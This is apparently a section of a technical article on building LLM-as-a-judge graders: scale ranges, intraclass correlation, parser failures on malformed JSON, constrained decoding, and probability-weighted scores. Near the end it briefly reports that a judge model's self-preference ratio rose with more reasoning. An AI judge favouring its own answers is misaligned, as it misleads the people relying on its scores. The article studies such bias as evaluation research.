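A grader can also get a finer total without asking the judge for finer scores, by having the judge score each criterion and computing the weighted total in code without rounding. Three scores from 1 to 5 with weights of 50/30/20 can produce 39 different totals, from 1.0 to 5.0. With the same weights, three pass/fail verdicts can produce seven totals, compared with four possible fractions from "0/3" to "3/3". The totals may still cluster if a halo effect makes the criterion scores alike.

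### The case for 0 to 5

More levels help to distinguish texts, but a grade also has to be neither too high nor too low. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on all three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, whose subjects included news summaries, general conversation, toxicity and factual questions.

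For each scale, the researchers compared the average human score of every item with the average model score, using an intraclass correlation. With two sets of scores for n items, the formula is

ICC = (M_I − M_E) / (M_I + M_E + (2/n)(M_R − M_E))

M_I measures the variation between items, M_R the difference in level between the two sets, and M_E the disagreement that remains. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the intraclass correlation falls if the models score every item one point higher than the humans do, because M_R grows.

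Across all tasks, the students' and the models' scores agreed most on the 0-to-5 scale and least on the 0-to-10 scale. The best scale varied between benchmarks, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. Because both groups changed scales, it is unclear which group's scoring shifted.

Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so they tested the range of the numbers rather than how coarse they are. Their study therefore doesn't show that six levels are better than 101. When they converted each model's scores to a common range, the scores from the three scales agreed well for toxicity and sentence similarity but much less for conversations and summaries, especially with weaker models. This means a model that scores a text 3.5 out of 5 won't always score it 70 out of 100.

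These results are compatible with those of Gondara and colleagues, who found that a 0-to-100 scale was best for picking the top response. Ranking works best when few responses tie, whereas agreement with human scores depends on the judge's scores being at the right level. A 0-to-5 scale with one decimal place might serve both purposes, provided the judge uses the decimals. A grader can check this by counting how many scores end in .0 or .5.

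### When the parser can't read the answer

Biskupski and Kleber tested whether 37 models could follow four formatting instructions. The models ranged from tiny open models to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most are now at least two years old. Each model judged 15 harmless texts and was assessed only on the form of its answers.

In Biskupski and Kleber's study of 37 models, those with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put their verdict in double brackets and included a JSON object somewhere in their reply. Only a few of the 37 consistently returned the JSON object and nothing else. Models were also inconsistent when the prompt asked for an explanation followed by the verdict at the very end. Even the large Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and added stray spaces to labels and verdicts, so Biskupski and Kleber made their parser more tolerant to keep it in the study. They excluded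 seven models that produced usable JSON less than 90% of the time.

Newer judges can produce the required form far more reliably. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 graded answers to cybersecurity questions in 486,620 calls. It returned valid JSON in 100.00% of the calls for multiple-choice questions and 99.99% for open-ended ones. But all the calls went to one strong model and required only three short fields, with a verdict of CORRECT or INCORRECT. A long weighted rubric gives a judge more chances to make an error.

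Valid JSON can also contain a wrong verdict. The researchers picked 120 cases that were likely to be difficult, and human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 had judged 113 of them correctly. In some of its seven errors, it gave credit for an answer that the tested model had mentioned but never settled on.

Not every judge in 2026 studies follows the required form. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) required exactly one JSON object naming the better of two answers, or a tie. The small open model Devstral Small 2 wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in a Markdown code fence (backquotes that mark a block of code), and the strict parser rejected all 211. The study had set a 1% limit on unreadable replies, so it reported no accuracy for this judge. Pombal and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, asked for JSON "in markdown format", so the same reply can be valid for one parser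 and an error for another.

Removing the fences would be easy, but the failures show why a grader should never just discard unreadable replies:

| Instruction to the judge | Two identical answers | A better and a worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer overall | 22 of 102 replies unreadable | 166 of 204 unreadable |
| Pick one only if it is materially better | 0 of 102 unreadable | 23 of 204 unreadable |

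Both instructions required the same JSON object, but the first led to about eight times as many unreadable replies. Under the first instruction, dropping the unreadable replies would have kept 78% of the verdicts on identical answers but only 19% of those on answers that differed in quality, so the remaining sample would no longer have represented the original.

An example from Berriche and colleagues shows how far such an omission can distort a result, although the model in it was taking a test rather than acting as a judge. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its score was 100% when only readable answers were counted and 0.2% when all the questions were.

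A missing verdict can silently change the weights in a rubric. Suppose accuracy counts for 50%, clarity for 30% and style for 20%. If the parser can't read the accuracy score and the code divides by the remaining weights, the total becomes 60% clarity and 40% style. Recording the missing score as zero keeps the weights but lowers the student's score because of the judge's mistake. Rerunning the judge is usually better, as long as the grader records how often this happens and stops after a fixed number of attempts.

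Some failures come from the judge's output settings. Berriche and colleagues found one benchmark that limited answers to five tokens, although the service running GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because letters the parser found in the error messages happened to match correct answers. Raising the limit brought the score to 81.4%. Another benchmark cut off a model's output at the first line break, which came during its reasoning, before it gave an answer. A judge that reasons before scoring can fail in the same ways.

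Software can also enforce the required format by blocking any token that would break it. This prevents missing brackets, but it doesn't make the score reliable. Suppose a judge puts 96% of the probability on words that would begin an explanation, such as "The", and spreads the other 4% over the digits. If only digits are allowed, the judge returns the most likely digit, even though all the digits together had only 4% of the probability.

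### Getting finer scores from a coarse scale

Gondara and colleagues note that their tie counts apply to judges that always return the most likely answer. The score can instead be the probability-weighted mean described in the first section, which the grading method G-Eval used in 2023. This mean can change even when the most likely answer does not. If a judge gives 4 a probability of 0.60 and 3 a probability of 0.40, the mean is 3.60. If new weights in the rubric change the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the mean falls to 3.55, but the most likely answer is still 4. The same calculation turns pass/fail verdicts into scores between 0 and 1. Gondara and colleagues expect it to remove most ties, but they did not test it.

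The method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it is awkward for scores that take several tokens to write. The average is also only a more precise version of the judge's assessment, so if the judge ignored the weights, the average is still unweighted.

Averaging many randomly sampled scores of the same text doesn't require the probabilities, but detecting small differences this way takes many samples. Detecting the fall from 3.60 to 3.55 on a single essay, at two standard errors, takes almost 800 samples under each set of weights. Spreading the samples over 40 essays whose scores shift by a similar amount reduces this to about 20 per essay. If a judge returns the same number every time, repeating the call gives no new information.

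Asking for reasons before the score addresses a different problem by giving the judge room to work out the weighted sum. The required form must leave a place for those reasons. In the JSON object of Biskupski and Kleber, the explanation comes before the verdict and can influence it. The judge of Berriche and colleagues gives its justification after the verdict, too late to affect it. The prompt in *CARE* requires a detailed analysis of every criterion but forbids any text outside a JSON object that contains only "0" and "1", so the judge has nowhere to write the analysis unless it reasons separately before it answers.

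Written reasons can also make probability averaging less useful, because once a judge has written that an essay deserves a 4, nearly all the probability falls on "4". Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning often narrowed the distribution in this way. Reasons don't add levels to the scale either, so a judge that has correctly calculated 3.5 still has to round it if the form permits only whole numbers.

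Pombal and colleagues varied how much two judges reasoned before checking IFEval criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 84% of verdicts at its default setting and on 92% with low, medium or high reasoning effort. GPT-5 rose only from 90% at low effort to 92% at high effort. Self-preference didn't fall for either judge, and Claude's self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to between 1.55 and 1.63. Claude may not have overrated its own answers more often, since the ratio also rises if a judge's generosity toward other models' answers falls more than its generosity toward its own.
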